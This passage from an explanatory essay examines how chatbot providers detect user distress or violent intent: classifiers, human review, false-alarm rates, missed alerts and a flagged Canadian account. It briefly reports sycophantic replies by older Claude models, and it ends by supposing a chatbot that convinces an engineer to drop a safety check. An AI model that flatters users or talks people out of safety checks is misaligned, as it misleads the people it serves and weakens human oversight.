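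Replacing the model also leaves the earlier conversation in place. In Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users*, researchers had newer Claude models continue real conversations in which an older one might have been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of them and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Nobody had selected the conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. Anthropic attributes the gap to a trade-off between warmth and pushing back. It had trained Haiku to push back more, sometimes more than users liked.

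### Machines that read for signs of distress

Because readers report so little, providers use software to monitor conversations. Claude.ai has a classifier, a small AI model that scans them for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it finds any, a banner directs the user to a helpline or a trained counsellor.

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), classifiers, reasoning models and other tools flag possible violence or other violations, and trained reviewers then read the material in context. The reviewers can dismiss the case, refer it for investigation or close the account. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

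OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar system for users at risk of self-harm. An adult names a friend or relative in advance. If the software detects a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert that person, and a small team reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If alerted, the contact learns only the general reason for concern. The feature is optional, so it doesn't help people who never switch it on or have nobody to name.

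Like the independent experts whom Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wanted in 2012, these reviewers took no part in the conversation, have a narrow question to answer, and can act on the answer. But they see only what the software passes to them.

False alarms limit how much an automated filter can pass on for review. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports a classifier that caught 96% of messages showing psychosis and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. In its test, about one message in seven showed psychosis, and 94% of the flags were right. If only 0.01% of messages showed psychosis, as OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, about 1% of the flags would be right.

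If a classifier with the same false-alarm rate checked 100 million conversations a day, it would wrongly flag a million of them. At five minutes each, reading those would take more than 10,000 full-time reviewers. About 100 reviewers could keep up only if the false-alarm rate were 1 in 10,000, and a setting that strict would miss more of the real cases. For much the same reason, Moore and colleagues recommend their own labelling tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before human readers.

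Outside tests have found misses of several kinds:

- Mount Sinai researchers tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's medical service, and found that its suicide alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when a user described a specific plan, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai raises concerns over ChatGPT triage safety*.
- Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer the user to help.
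- Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews technology for families, sent ChatGPT 450 prompts about teenage safety and triggered two alerts to parents. OpenAI disputes the findings, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Not every prompt necessarily called for an alert, so this is not a failure rate of 448 in 450.

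Misses in real use are harder to measure, because nobody reads the conversations that the software clears. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 conversations with a mental-health chatbot, clinicians read a random 600 without seeing the software's verdicts. The rule of three, applied to those 600, gives an upper limit of 1 in 200 on the rate of missed cases, so the study could not rule out 100 missed cases in the 20,000.

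Human review can also fail. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a ChatGPT user in Canada for possible violence. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that reviewers closed the account but did not tell the police because they saw no credible and imminent plan. Police allege that eight months later the user killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge before taking her own life, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). She had also opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

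Neither source claims that ChatGPT persuaded her of anything. The case is relevant because a trained person made the decision after an automated step, much as a gatekeeper would. In the months after closing the account, OpenAI loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police, and O'Leary wrote that it would refer such an account if it found one today. Under the looser criteria, police will also visit some people who would never have hurt anyone.

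All of these systems look mainly for users who are in distress or mean harm. If a chatbot calmly convinces an engineer that a safety check is unnecessary, the engineer shows no sign of either.
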